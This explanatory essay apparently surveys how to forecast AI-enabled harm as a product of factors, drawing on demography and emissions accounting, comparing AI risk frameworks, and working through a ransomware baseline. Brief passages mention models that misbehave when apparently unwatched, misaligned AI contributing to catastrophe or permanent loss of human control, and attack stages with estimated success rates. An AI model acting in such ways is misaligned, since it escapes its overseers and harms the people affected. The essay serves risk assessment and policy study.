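# Forecasting AI-enabled harm as a product of a few factors

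## What does it mean to forecast a harm as a product of factors?

Forecasting a harm as a product of factors means expressing it as several quantities multiplied together, estimating each quantity separately, and multiplying the estimates. Risk assessors in many industries have long multiplied how often a dangerous sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much damage then follows. Climate modellers project carbon emissions from a similar product, the Kaya identity. Here the outcome is AI-enabled harm, which is harm that results from the use of an AI system, whether someone misuses the system or it fails in ordinary use.

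Such harm is difficult to forecast whole. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out, little data exists on losses that anyone can link directly to AI. Evidence about the parts may be better. An investigator may know roughly how many criminal groups run a certain kind of fraud, or what a victim usually loses, without knowing what AI does to the total. Murray and colleagues build their models of deliberate attacks from four parts:

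annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Multiplying the number of actors by attempts per actor per year gives attempts per year. Multiplying that by the chance of success gives successes per year, and multiplying again by damage per success gives dollars of damage per year. Suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim 50,000 dollars. That makes 1,000 attempts, 100 successes and 5 million dollars of harm a year. Checking that the units cancel catches the common mistake of using damage averaged over all attempts, including failures, which counts the chance of success twice.

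A forecast can be badly wrong even when its units cancel, if the forecaster averages over the wrong things. Suppose 90 amateurs make one attempt a year each and succeed 2 per cent of the time, while ten professionals make 20 attempts each and succeed half the time. Together they make 290 attempts, of which about 102 succeed, a rate of 35 per cent. But the success rate averaged over actors is only 6.8 per cent, and a forecaster who used that figure would expect about 20 successes. The chance of success has to be averaged over attempts, and the damage over successes.

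Accidents have no attackers to count, so harm in ordinary use can be forecast with a shorter product, exposure times harm rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". If exposure is measured in miles driven or conversations held, the harm rate is the harm per mile or per conversation.

### Identity, probability chain, causal claim

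People use the same multiplication to make different claims. The weakest is an identity, which is true by definition. If "attempts per actor" means all attempts divided by all actors, and "chance of success" means successes divided by attempts, then everything cancels except total damage, and no observation could refute the equation. Sociologists have made this complaint about a well-known similar equation, I = PAT, which gives environmental impact as population times affluence (consumption per person) times technology (impact per unit of consumption). *Environmental Sociology 2004 Spring* (2004), an American Sociological Association newsletter, calls it "an accounting equation that must balance by definition", and therefore a poor tool for testing hypotheses. An identity is still useful to a forecaster, because anyone who knows the four factors knows the harm, and two people who disagree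 about the harm must disagree about at least one factor.

A chain of conditional probabilities looks much like the basic product, but it yields only a probability. Murray and colleagues cite one that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the chance of a harmful scenario. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, and by the probability that harm occurs given the misuse. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the scenario has a probability of 0.06. The laws of probability guarantee this result if each number is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying unconditional probabilities can give the wrong answer, because an attacker who has got past one defence is probably better than average at getting past the next. The chance of success in the basic product is often a small chain of this sort, since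 an attack may need several tactics to work in turn. To get dollars per year from a chain, a forecaster still has to multiply by the number of attempts and the damage per successful attempt.

Most forecasters want to make the stronger, causal claim that if an AI system doubles the chance of success, annual harm will double. This can be false, because it assumes that the other three factors stay unchanged. Easier attacks may attract more attackers, in which case harm more than doubles, or they may frighten victims into keeping better backups, which reduces the damage per success. In both cases annual harm still equals the product of the four factors, but the forecast is wrong.

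For example, I = PAT, read causally, implies that a country emits twice as much as an otherwise identical country with half the population. In *Effects of population and affluence on CO2 emissions*, Dietz and Rosa (1997) replaced the fixed proportions with a statistical model that they could test against national emissions data. They found that emissions rose more than proportionally with population among the largest nations, which contradicts the causal reading. It doesn't contradict I = PAT as an identity, because the technology term is defined as whatever population and affluence don't account for.

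In work on AI, the causal claim usually compares a factor, or the harm itself, with a baseline, which is its level when attackers have no AI or only negligible help from it. The uplift is the change from that baseline, usually expressed as a ratio. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead uses a difference. It multiplies volume, chance of success and harm per success, once with AI and once without, and subtracts the second product from the first. Murray and colleagues argue that putting a number on the claim makes it easier to tell when the claim is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals do not move, reviewers can see that something in the model is wrong. They could hardly do that if it had predicted only that damage would rise "significantly".

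### What "proximate" means

The causal reading is safest when the factors act directly on the outcome. Demographers have long used this idea. In 1956 Kingsley Davis and Judith Blake observed that social influences on fertility can act only through a limited set of intermediate variables, and listed eleven. According to the lecture notes *Proximate Determinants* (2017), John Bongaarts recast the list as eight "proximate determinants" in 1978 and argued that only four varied enough between populations to matter much.

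Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, distinguishes proximate determinants, such as contraceptive use, from influences such as income and education. If one proximate determinant changes and the others stay the same, fertility necessarily changes. A change in income or education affects fertility only if it changes a proximate determinant. More schooling, for example, might delay marriage, shorten breastfeeding, or do neither. The proximate factors of a harm are proximate in the same sense. A new AI model or a police crackdown can change the annual damage from attacks only by changing how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed, or how much damage each success does.

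Bongaarts's formula starts from a biological maximum and cuts it down:

TFR = Cm × Cc × Ca × Ci × TF

TFR is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. TF is total fecundity, the number she would have if none of the listed factors reduced it, conventionally about 15.3. The four indices stand for marriage (Cm), contraception (Cc), abortion (Ca) and the infertile months after a birth (Ci), which breastfeeding prolongs. Each index ranges from 0, complete suppression of fertility, to 1, no effect. The indices have no units, so both sides of the equation are in births per woman.

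Each index is calculated from its own small model. Ci, the index for infertility after a birth, starts from a typical interval between births for a woman who does not breastfeed. In the lecture notes this is 20 months, made up of 1.5 infertile months, 7.5 months waiting to conceive, 2 months for lost pregnancies and 9 months of pregnancy. If the infertile period lasts i months instead of 1.5, the interval becomes 18.5 + i, so Ci = 20 / (18.5 + i). If i is 17, the index falls to 0.56. For contraception, the original formula is Cc = 1 − 1.08ue, where u is the proportion of married women using a method, e is its average effectiveness, and 1.08 adjusts for users being more likely than non-users to be fertile.

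For the United States in 1965, the notes give values of 0.61 for marriage, 0.31 for contraception, 1.00 for abortion and 0.93 for infertility after birth. The product of these four values and 15.3 is 2.7 children per woman, and the recorded rate was 2.72.

A good match in one country is weak evidence for the model, because anyone can make the equation hold exactly there by dividing recorded fertility by the four indices and calling the result TF. The model also claims that TF is about the same everywhere, which could be false. Bongaarts tested this claim in 2015 with surveys from 36 developing countries. He calculated TF for each country, averaged the 36 values, and used the average to predict each country's fertility from its indices. The original model's predictions were too high by an average of 1.19 births per woman, compared with a recorded average of 4.46, and the errors had a standard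 deviation of 1.47. His revised model was off by 0.04 births on average, with a standard deviation of 0.61.

The figure of 0.04 makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the average TF came from the same countries it was then used to predict. The spread of the errors is a better guide. By the lecture notes' calculation, the revised model accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of fertility. That is good for such a simple formula, but well short of the 100 per cent that Bongaarts says the proximate determinants should explain if measured and modelled accurately. The model predicts 4.9 births per woman in Zambia, where the survey found 6.2, and 3.7 in Nepal, where the survey found 2.6. The TF values for the two countries are 19.2 and 10.8, so TF is only roughly constant. Bongaarts suggests that the misses come from errors in the fertility figures,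 the measured indices and the equations, along with real differences in fecundity, and says that nobody can tell how much each contributes.

Bongaarts's revision still multiplied the factors together but corrected how they were calculated. The old marriage index assumed that only women in a marriage or settled union have children. This failed badly in Namibia, where sex outside such unions is relatively common, and counting all women exposed to pregnancy raised the country's index from 0.30 to 0.74. The old model also counted some women twice, as protected by contraception and as infertile after a birth, and the revision removed this overlap. Bongaarts also let contraceptive effectiveness vary by both age and method, replaced a poorly supported estimate of how many births an abortion averts, and built the national indices from separate figures for each age group, with different weights for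 each index. Finally, because a pregnancy takes nine months and the surveys count births over the previous three years, he matched fertility with the determinants as they stood 27 months before each survey.

### Turning the product into a sum

When a forecast multiplies factors together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed to a change. Suppose that, from the invented baseline of 5 million dollars, AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, attempts per actor by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage per success by 1.1. Harm rises to 3.96 times the baseline, or 19.8 million dollars. That is an increase of 296 per cent, although the separate increases of 50, 20, 100 and 10 per cent add up to only 180 per cent, because each increase also multiplies the effect of the others. If the changes are applied one at a time, each factor's share depends on the order. The extra actors account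 for 17 per cent of the increase if they come first and 45 per cent if they come last.

Logarithms remove the difficulty, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The order then makes no difference, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by that sum.

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Natural log of ratio | Share of log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
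| Actors | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 29% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Damage per success (dollars) | 50,000 | 55,000 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 7% |
| Annual harm (dollars) | 5 million | 19.8 million | 3.96 | 1.376 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 99 because of rounding.) A factor's share of the log change, shown in the last column, can differ from the share of the increase in harm that reversing that factor would remove. The chance of success accounts for half of the log change, but a defence that brought it back to its old level would cut harm from 19.8 to 9.9 million dollars, removing two-thirds of the increase. Someone deciding where to spend money on defence needs the two-thirds figure.

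Shares also look odd when factors pull in opposite directions. According to the figures in the lecture notes, later marriage, contraception and abortion all lowered fertility in South Korea between 1960 and 1970, while shorter breastfeeding raised it. Their log shares of the modelled fall are about 49, 55, 33 and minus 37 per cent respectively. These add up to 100, but it would be strange to say that contraception caused 55 per cent of the decline.

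A more serious problem is that the shares add up to 100 per cent however poor the model is. *Marriage, contraception, and fertility decline in Egypt* (Hendy, Rehim and colleagues, 2026) applied the original formula to surveys from 2014 and 2021. Marriage accounted for 63.7 per cent of the change in the model, contraception for 32.2 and infertility after birth for 4.1. But in the model, fertility fell from 2.82 to 1.58 births per woman, while the recorded rate fell from 3.50 to 2.85. For the indices to fit the recorded rates, total fecundity would have to be 19 births per woman in 2014 and nearly 28 in 2021, far above the figure for any of Bongaarts's 36 countries. At least one index is almost certainly wrong, and the shares don't show which. Hendy and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as causes of the real decline.

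### Choosing the factors

A good set of factors is small. In the encyclopedia entry *Fertility, Proximate Determinants of*, Bongaarts explains how he reduced seven determinants to four. He considered how strongly fertility responds to each one and how much each one varies between populations or over time. He could leave out the risk of miscarriage because it scored low on both. In a plain product, a 10 per cent rise in any factor raises harm by 10 per cent, so only the variation helps a forecaster choose between factors. Keeping factors that hardly vary can make a forecast less accurate, because each one needs an estimate and the errors multiply. If four estimates are each twice the true value, the forecast overstates the harm sixteenfold.

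The set of factors should also be complete, meaning that it accounts for every way the harm can happen. Namibia is an example of what happens when it doesn't. In the basic product, the most likely gap is the money victims spend cleaning up after failed attacks, which "damage per success" leaves out.

Overlap between factors causes the opposite error, as with the women whose protection from pregnancy was counted twice in the old fertility model. If software retries a failed break-in a hundred times, a forecaster using the basic product can treat this as a hundred attempts or as one attempt with a higher chance of success. Either method works, but raising both factors counts the software's effect twice.

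The hardest condition to meet is measuring each factor separately. According to the lecture notes, data on abortion are so scarce and unreliable that demographers often calculate the abortion index as a residual, from whatever the other factors fail to explain. The equation then balances by construction, so checking that it balances no longer tests anything. The same problem arises when a forecaster calculates the number of attackers by dividing recorded losses by the other three factors.

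More than one set of factors can meet all these conditions and still lead to different conclusions. MacKellar, Lutz and colleagues (1995), in *Population, Households and CO2 Emissions*, broke down the growth in the world's commercial energy use between 1970 and 1990 in two ways. They attributed 18.2 per cent of the annual increase to demographic growth in industrialised countries when they counted people, but 41.5 per cent when they counted households, because households there had become smaller and more numerous. Both calculations rest on identities, so we can't choose between them by arithmetic. MacKellar and colleagues prefer households for activities like heating and car travel, which household members share, and they ask anyone who picks a unit to justify it on such grounds. Someone forecasting attacks must likewise decide whether an "actor" is a person or a gang. If gangs are splitting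 into smaller ones, the number of attackers will rise when gangs are counted but not when people are, though the annual harm is the same either way.

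## Which factors have been proposed for harm caused with AI?

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have proposed about a dozen sets of factors for AI-enabled harm. The sets use many of the same terms, but only some of the proposals multiply the factors. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), industrial risk standards define the level of risk as "some combination" of how severe and how likely the consequences are, which could be a product or a lookup table.

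### Frequency, success and damage

Murray and colleagues multiply their four factors (actors, attempts per actor, chance of success, damage per success) separately for each scenario, which they define by its attacker, target and method of attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* merges actors and attempts into a yearly volume of attacks, and adds a multiplier for the release condition (how a developer makes a model available). Both products are measured in harm per year, so anyone can later compare the forecasts with estimated losses.

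Some products have no such unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI company's rule, under which every hazard gets a score between 1 and 64:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Despite its name, the last term is high when a hazard is hard to detect or predict. The evaluators gave the company 0 per cent for a precisely defined methodology because they could not tell how it arrives at the scores. Even well-explained scores would be awkward to multiply, because they can at best rank hazards. If a company gives "frequent" a 4 and "occasional" a 2, frequent hazards don't necessarily occur twice as often, so a combined score of 32 doesn't necessarily mean twice the harm of a 16.

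*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar factors to a single answer from a language model. It weighs the harm of the attack the answer would help with against how much the answer raises the chance that someone completes it. That increase depends on how much of the work the answer does and how much expertise the attacker would need without it. Because this measures uplift from one response, forecasting annual harm would also require knowing how many attackers ask for such help.

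### Capability, misuse and harm

The three-step chain described earlier, in which a capability exists, someone misuses it and harm follows, comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The paper gives the chain only as a "simplified" example, although Murray and colleagues present it as the formula the paper suggests applying. Assessors are supposed to write out the steps of their own scenario, accounting for any effect one step has on the odds of the next and for the number of opportunities in the period they are assessing.

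The number of opportunities for harm can greatly change the estimate. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm from a single interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year may be much higher. If one conversation in a billion leads to a certain harm, independently of the others, and people hold a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one case that year is about 63 per cent. An assessor who gives a "probability of misuse" therefore has to say whether it refers to one user, one conversation or a year of use by everyone.

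Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors rate severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood on a nine-level scale, from odds of 1:1 down to less than one in a trillion. Instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, assessors use a table to convert each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The researchers chose broad bands because there are no records to support exact probabilities for unprecedented events, and a figure like 0.06 would overstate what the assessor knows.

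When several scenarios concern the same part of an AI system, the overall rating is the highest risk level among them, so milder scenarios can't lower it. This is a sensible way to draw attention to the worst case, but it doesn't forecast total harm. Ten scenarios at level 6 get the same rating as one, even though their expected losses would add up.

### Working backwards from recorded incidents

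Forecasters of accidents often start with a count of incidents and try to take it apart. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes such counts as a mixture of three things, which amounts to this product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Reporting propensity is the share of harmful events that are recorded. If the number of recorded events doubles, people may be using the systems twice as much, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, or greater interest among journalists may have doubled the share of events that are recorded.

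*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) splits reporting into more factors. It treats harms from mental-health chatbots, for example, much as an epidemiologist would treat cases of a disease. It divides the counts by a proxy for exposure, corrects for the days or months between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to spot bursts of public attention. Because none of these factors describes attackers, they work equally well for accidents and misuse, but they can show only that the harm rate has risen, not why.

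### Factors without multiplication

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose three stages for assessing how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. Testers first establish plausibility by getting the system to do the task at least once. They then measure performance, which includes cost, reliability and any improvement over the methods attackers already have. Finally, investigators look for observed use through company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

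The stages are kinds of evidence about the same likelihood, so it would be a mistake to give each one a probability and multiply. Once investigators have caught criminals using a system for fraud, they know the use is plausible, and multiplying by an old plausibility estimate of 0.3 would wrongly cut the forecast by 70 per cent. The stages are more useful for estimating the factors to be multiplied. Performance tests give some evidence of the chance of success, and observed use gives some evidence of how often people try. Both kinds of evidence have gaps, because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may just have used the wrong prompt, and malicious users hide what they do.

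*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treating harm as a product of factors. It covers harm from models that a company uses internally, either because the model misbehaves or because an employee abuses it. In both cases harm requires means, motive and opportunity together, so removing any one of them prevents the harm, just as a product is zero if any factor is zero. But Delaney and colleagues ask companies for evidence about each factor, not for probabilities. They want the argument for safety to survive if new evidence undermines one part of it. They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to fail first, as models improve, and arguments about motive to matter most in the long run.

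*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) uses three similar factors to sort biological AI tools into risk tiers: capability, accessibility and potential consequences. Protein design, for example, may be in the moderate tier on its own but move higher when the user can also get DNA synthesised or works in a laboratory. The factors interact, but the tiers are rules of thumb, not calculated values.

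The most explicit objection to multiplying factors comes from Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), which analyses how AI might contribute to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence. Their factors include capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment or misuse, and weak safeguards. Multiplying these would give a score of zero if any one of them were zero, which they argue is often wrong. An AI system with no direct access to tools can still do harm through people who act on its advice, and a single action can have lasting effects even if the system never runs again.

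They therefore give each pathway to catastrophe its own list. The list for misuse leaves out autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, because a system can make a malicious user more capable without doing much on its own. To show how factors might reinforce one another without each being essential, they sketch this score:

score = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The z's are the factors, the b's are weights, and the last sum covers pairs of factors that act together. The function σ converts the total to a number strictly between 0 and 1, so a zero for one factor no longer makes the result zero. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no weights and decline to estimate the probability of any of the three outcomes.

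The objection is a good one against multiplying characteristics of an AI system, but it is much weaker against multiplying proximate factors. If nobody attempts an attack, or no attempt succeeds, then successful attacks do no damage, and the product is correctly zero. Autonomy and persistence are less direct causes, which might raise the number of attempts or the chance of success. Delaney and colleagues also avoid the problem, by leaving accidental failures out of their scope. They can then fairly say that the remaining harms require a motive.

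*CENTRY* (November 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, adds components of risk instead of multiplying factors as other proposals do. It splits a system's risk into parts for its data, hardware and model, and uses these to diagnose problems and allocate a safety budget. It does not claim that the parts are causally independent. The rating procedure determines which part includes any interaction between them.

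| Proposal | Type of harm | Factors | Multiplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Deliberate attacks | Actors, attempts per actor, chance of success, damage per success | Yes |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Cyber and biological misuse | Attack volume, chance of success, harm per success, release condition | Yes |
| Company rule in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Hazards from the company's AI | Likelihood, severity, observability | Yes, as scores |
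| Wisakanto and colleagues | Any harmful scenario; the example covers misuse | Capability exists, misuse given capability, harm given misuse; severity | Probabilities only; a table adds severity |
| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Any harm with countable events | Exposure, harm rate, reporting propensity | In effect, but used in reverse |
| Goldstein and Sastry | Malicious use of general-purpose AI | Plausibility, performance, observed use | No |
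| Delaney and colleagues | Misbehaving models and insiders at AI companies | Means, motive, opportunity | No, though harm needs all three |
| *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* | Biological misuse | Capability, accessibility, consequence | No; sorted into tiers |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, collapse, permanent disempowerment | Capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment or misuse, weak safeguards | No |
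| *CENTRY* | Risk from one monitored system | Data, hardware, model | No; added |

### Where capability, access, intent and defence enter

Most of the lists that don't multiply their factors include capability as a separate factor, but the formulas that multiply factors to forecast harm from attacks do not. Murray and colleagues account for capability through risk indicators, which are measurable facts about a model, such as benchmark scores, from which they infer the other factors. A more capable model might raise the chance of success, the number of attempts, or both. Wisakanto and colleagues include the probability that the capability exists as a factor. This factor is informative before anyone has tested a model. Once testers have demonstrated the capability, the factor equals 1 and the forecast depends only on the remaining steps.

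Access is a separate factor in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, in the biosecurity tiers and in Sienicki and Sienicki's list. Murray and colleagues' product has no term for it, so opening a model to the public can show up only as more actors, more attempts or more success. Wisakanto and colleagues' chain combines access with intent, because the step "misused given that it exists" depends on who can reach the capability and who wants to abuse it. An official deciding whether to restrict access would have to split that step into access and intent.

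Intent is the hardest factor to observe. Delaney and colleagues look for it in staff vetting and in tests that give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave. When attacks are modeled as a product of factors, intent affects the number of actors and how often they try. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that misuse depends on people's skills, resources and intentions, but only their last stage, observed use, provides direct evidence of what people want to do. The incident-monitoring equation and *CENTRY*'s sum have no term for intent.

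Safeguards, which developers build into or around an AI system, differ from defences, which potential victims put up for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki have a factor for weak safeguards, including weak government oversight, and treat society's ability to recover separately. Delaney and colleagues cover a company's internal controls under opportunity, but have no factor for defences outside the company. In the formulas that multiply factors to estimate harm from attacks, defences lower the chance of success and the damage. Goldstein and Sastry exclude mitigation and prevention. Their stages can be used to establish that a model writes good ransomware, but the assessment would be the same whether or not a hospital had tested backups.

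### How closely harm has followed capability

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that harm so far "correlates only weakly" with capability. Its evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses, mostly from press reports. Many safety policies focus on the most capable models, often using the computing power used in training as a proxy for capability.

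Hoffmann first identified six ways in which harm comes about, using over 200 incidents that earlier researchers had analysed in detail but not chosen at random. The six are harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but doesn't suit its setting. She then classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the six still applied. AI failures played a part in 89 of the sampled incidents. In another 48, outsiders couldn't tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built a harmful one.

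The claim about capability rests on the number of incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. For example, when Chicago's police adopted an acoustic gunshot detector, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and officers then took longer to reach emergency callers. Cases like this show that a system can do harm without being advanced, but they don't measure the correlation between capability and harm, which would require rating each system's capability and comparing the ratings with the harm. The examples do support the more cautious wording in the report's discussion, that the propensity to harm is "not always tied" to capability.

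Incident counts also don't adjust for exposure. Suppose an advanced model causes harm in one use out of 10,000 and a scheduling program in one out of a million, but people use the scheduling program 1,000 times as often. The program will cause ten times as many incidents, even though the model is 100 times as dangerous per use. We should expect a weak correlation between capability and harm if harm is a product and the other factors vary enormously between systems. The finding is a good reason not to forecast harm from capability alone, but it doesn't show that harm would stay the same if a widely used system became more capable.

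Hoffmann notes that the press pays more attention to spectacular misuse, especially of generative AI, than to a badly fitted scheduling tool, so the database may understate harm from simple systems. Correcting for this would probably strengthen her argument. But a record of past incidents provides very little evidence about rare catastrophes, which most of the policies she criticises are meant to prevent.

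### Harms that resist the form

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes a similar exception for AI systems that automate AI research. Faster research could make several other risks worse but isn't tied to one way of causing harm, so the proposed threshold depends on the pace of AI progress.

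Harms that build up slowly can still be written as a product of factors. Hoffmann lists AI's energy consumption, students' overreliance on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships as harms that rarely appear as separate incidents, so an incident database will miss them. These harms lack a good record, but a forecaster can sometimes do without one. Emissions from AI, for example, are easy to write as queries × energy per query × emissions per unit of energy. Lost learning could be the number of students times the average loss, if researchers could measure the loss.

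Cascades are a more serious difficulty. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates linear paths to harm from non-linear ones, in which feedback loops or combinations of small failures produce an outsized result. Chin also distinguishes first-order effects from the second-order effects that follow from them, such as political instability after mass unemployment. Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are classed as linear and first-order. A product of attempts, success and damage fits this kind of harm best.

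Unemployment shows why some harms are hard to forecast as a product of a few factors. If one firm replaces 100 workers with AI, most of them may find new jobs within months, but the same workers may search for years if every firm in the region does so at once. The harm per lost job depends on how many other jobs have gone, so a forecaster can't multiply the number of lost jobs by a fixed harm rate. The political instability that might follow is even harder to forecast this way because it has no units to count.

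Wisakanto and colleagues try to include such effects in their assessment using "propagation operators", a catalogue of ways harm spreads. In one of their examples, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The small harms accumulate, other hospitals adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors gradually adapt their practice to the system. Assessors write a new scenario for each development and re-estimate its likelihood and severity. This makes them less likely to overlook a cascade, but they usually have to rely on structured expert judgement for effects on society, because data and tested models are scarce.

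Sienicki and Sienicki deal with the problem by adding a second branch. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E is any of their three permanent outcomes, then:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

The first part is a chain of conditional probabilities. The last term covers outcomes that arrive without any catastrophe, so there is no attack or accident to count. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until they no longer have institutions that can take those decisions back. Anyone who forecasts only the first part assumes that this gradual route has zero probability.

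Another option is to ask experts to rate the whole risk directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who did this. The risks included competition between AI developers, which would be very hard to split into attempts and successes. For dangerous AI capabilities that could cause mass harm through malice, misalignment or failure, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 was 21.5 per cent, assuming that organisations and governments added no further AI-specific protections. The 95 per cent interval, 16.9 to 26.4, is the uncertainty in that mean. If one expert said 5 per cent and another said 40, the two figures alone would not show whether they disagreed about the number of attackers, the strength of the defences or something else.

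## How is a four-factor model of AI-enabled cyberattacks filled with numbers?

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out that few published models explain how an AI system's skill at hacking turns into harm. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published nine such models in December 2025. Murray and colleagues set out the general method and its four factors in one paper, and a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), supplies the numbers.

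The method has six steps. The modellers choose attack scenarios, split each into factors, estimate the baseline, and choose risk indicators. They then ask experts how much AI changes each factor, and run a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the answers into a range for annual harm.

### Choosing and splitting the scenarios

Murray and colleagues grade attackers from amateurs to the best-resourced state hackers, using a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. They group targets by what attackers want from them, such as money, state secrets or control of machinery. For their scenarios, they kept only combinations of attacker, target and method that were common in the past, realistic and distinct from one another, and they revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts. They included two pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in the size of the victim, to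 check whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger targets.

They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The nine models therefore can't show how much AI helps cybercriminals on average, and it would be surprising if most of them showed no uplift.

Every scenario uses the same four factors. The chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the attack. Murray and colleagues take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 broad goals, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. They include a stage only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and leave it out if other stages already cover its effect. Hiding from security software, for example, matters throughout a ransomware attack, so they count it within the other stages. The model treats each stage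 as either a success or a failure, so a break-in that leaves traces counts the same as a clean one.

### A baseline for ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues publish the full working for one baseline, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with roughly a million dollars, who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator. They copy a firm's data, encrypt the originals, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenues of 10 to 50 million dollars. With negligible help from AI, the most likely values give:

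10 gangs × 200 attempts per gang × 0.064 chance of success × 0.8 million dollars per success ≈ 102 million dollars a year

Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues start from an estimate of 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware. They base this partly on the 193 affiliates that one large operator, LockBit, had at its peak. They assume that about a third are ten-person gangs, and round this to 200. They then assume that 40 per cent of these gangs target firms of this size, that 40 per cent of those that do both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of that smaller group break in by the route the scenario covers. That leaves nine or ten gangs.

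The second 40 per cent comes from a website's collection of ransomware statistics. Murray and colleagues also cite other figures, in which 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases involved data theft, though not all of those cases also involved encryption. Using 90 per cent instead would raise the number of gangs to 21 and double the estimated annual harm. Their range for the number of gangs, 1 to 40, includes that higher figure.

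Murray and colleagues consider three estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts each year. The first is about 150, which is what a gang could manage given the staff time each attack takes. For the second, they infer from court cases and victim counts that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year. That is about 35 for a gang of ten, which means 350 attempts at a 10 per cent success rate. The third assumes that a gang wants one paid ransom a month, which would take 400 attempts a year if 10 per cent succeed and 30 per cent of victims pay. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because they give most weight to staff time.

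The two higher estimates are shaky. The estimate of 350 rests mostly on records of successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be one person or a whole gang. If a gang had three or four successes a year, the same calculation would give 35 attempts instead of 350. Both estimates also assume a 10 per cent success rate, but the model's own rate of 6.4 per cent would raise them to about 550 and 625, above the top of the range. More fundamentally, a number of attempts calculated from the success rate isn't a separate measurement, a problem demographers also have with abortion.

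The 6.4 per cent is itself a product of nine stages:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

The first two numbers are the probabilities of getting into the network and of running malicious software there. Two preparatory stages have a probability of 1, because a gang that hasn't prepared doesn't make an attempt. There are almost no statistics on how often attackers get through each stage, so most of these values are judgements based on how small firms usually protect themselves. The estimate for running malicious software ranges from 20 to 90 per cent.

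Damage per success is the ransom plus the cost of recovery. Murray and colleagues assume that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, at an average of 550,000 dollars, which comes to 165,000 dollars per successful attack. They add 650,000 dollars for recovery, based on a survey by Sophos, a security company. This is probably too high for a typical ransomware attack, because Sophos asked firms about their most significant one. The total is 815,000 dollars, or roughly 0.8 million.

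### Benchmarks as risk indicators

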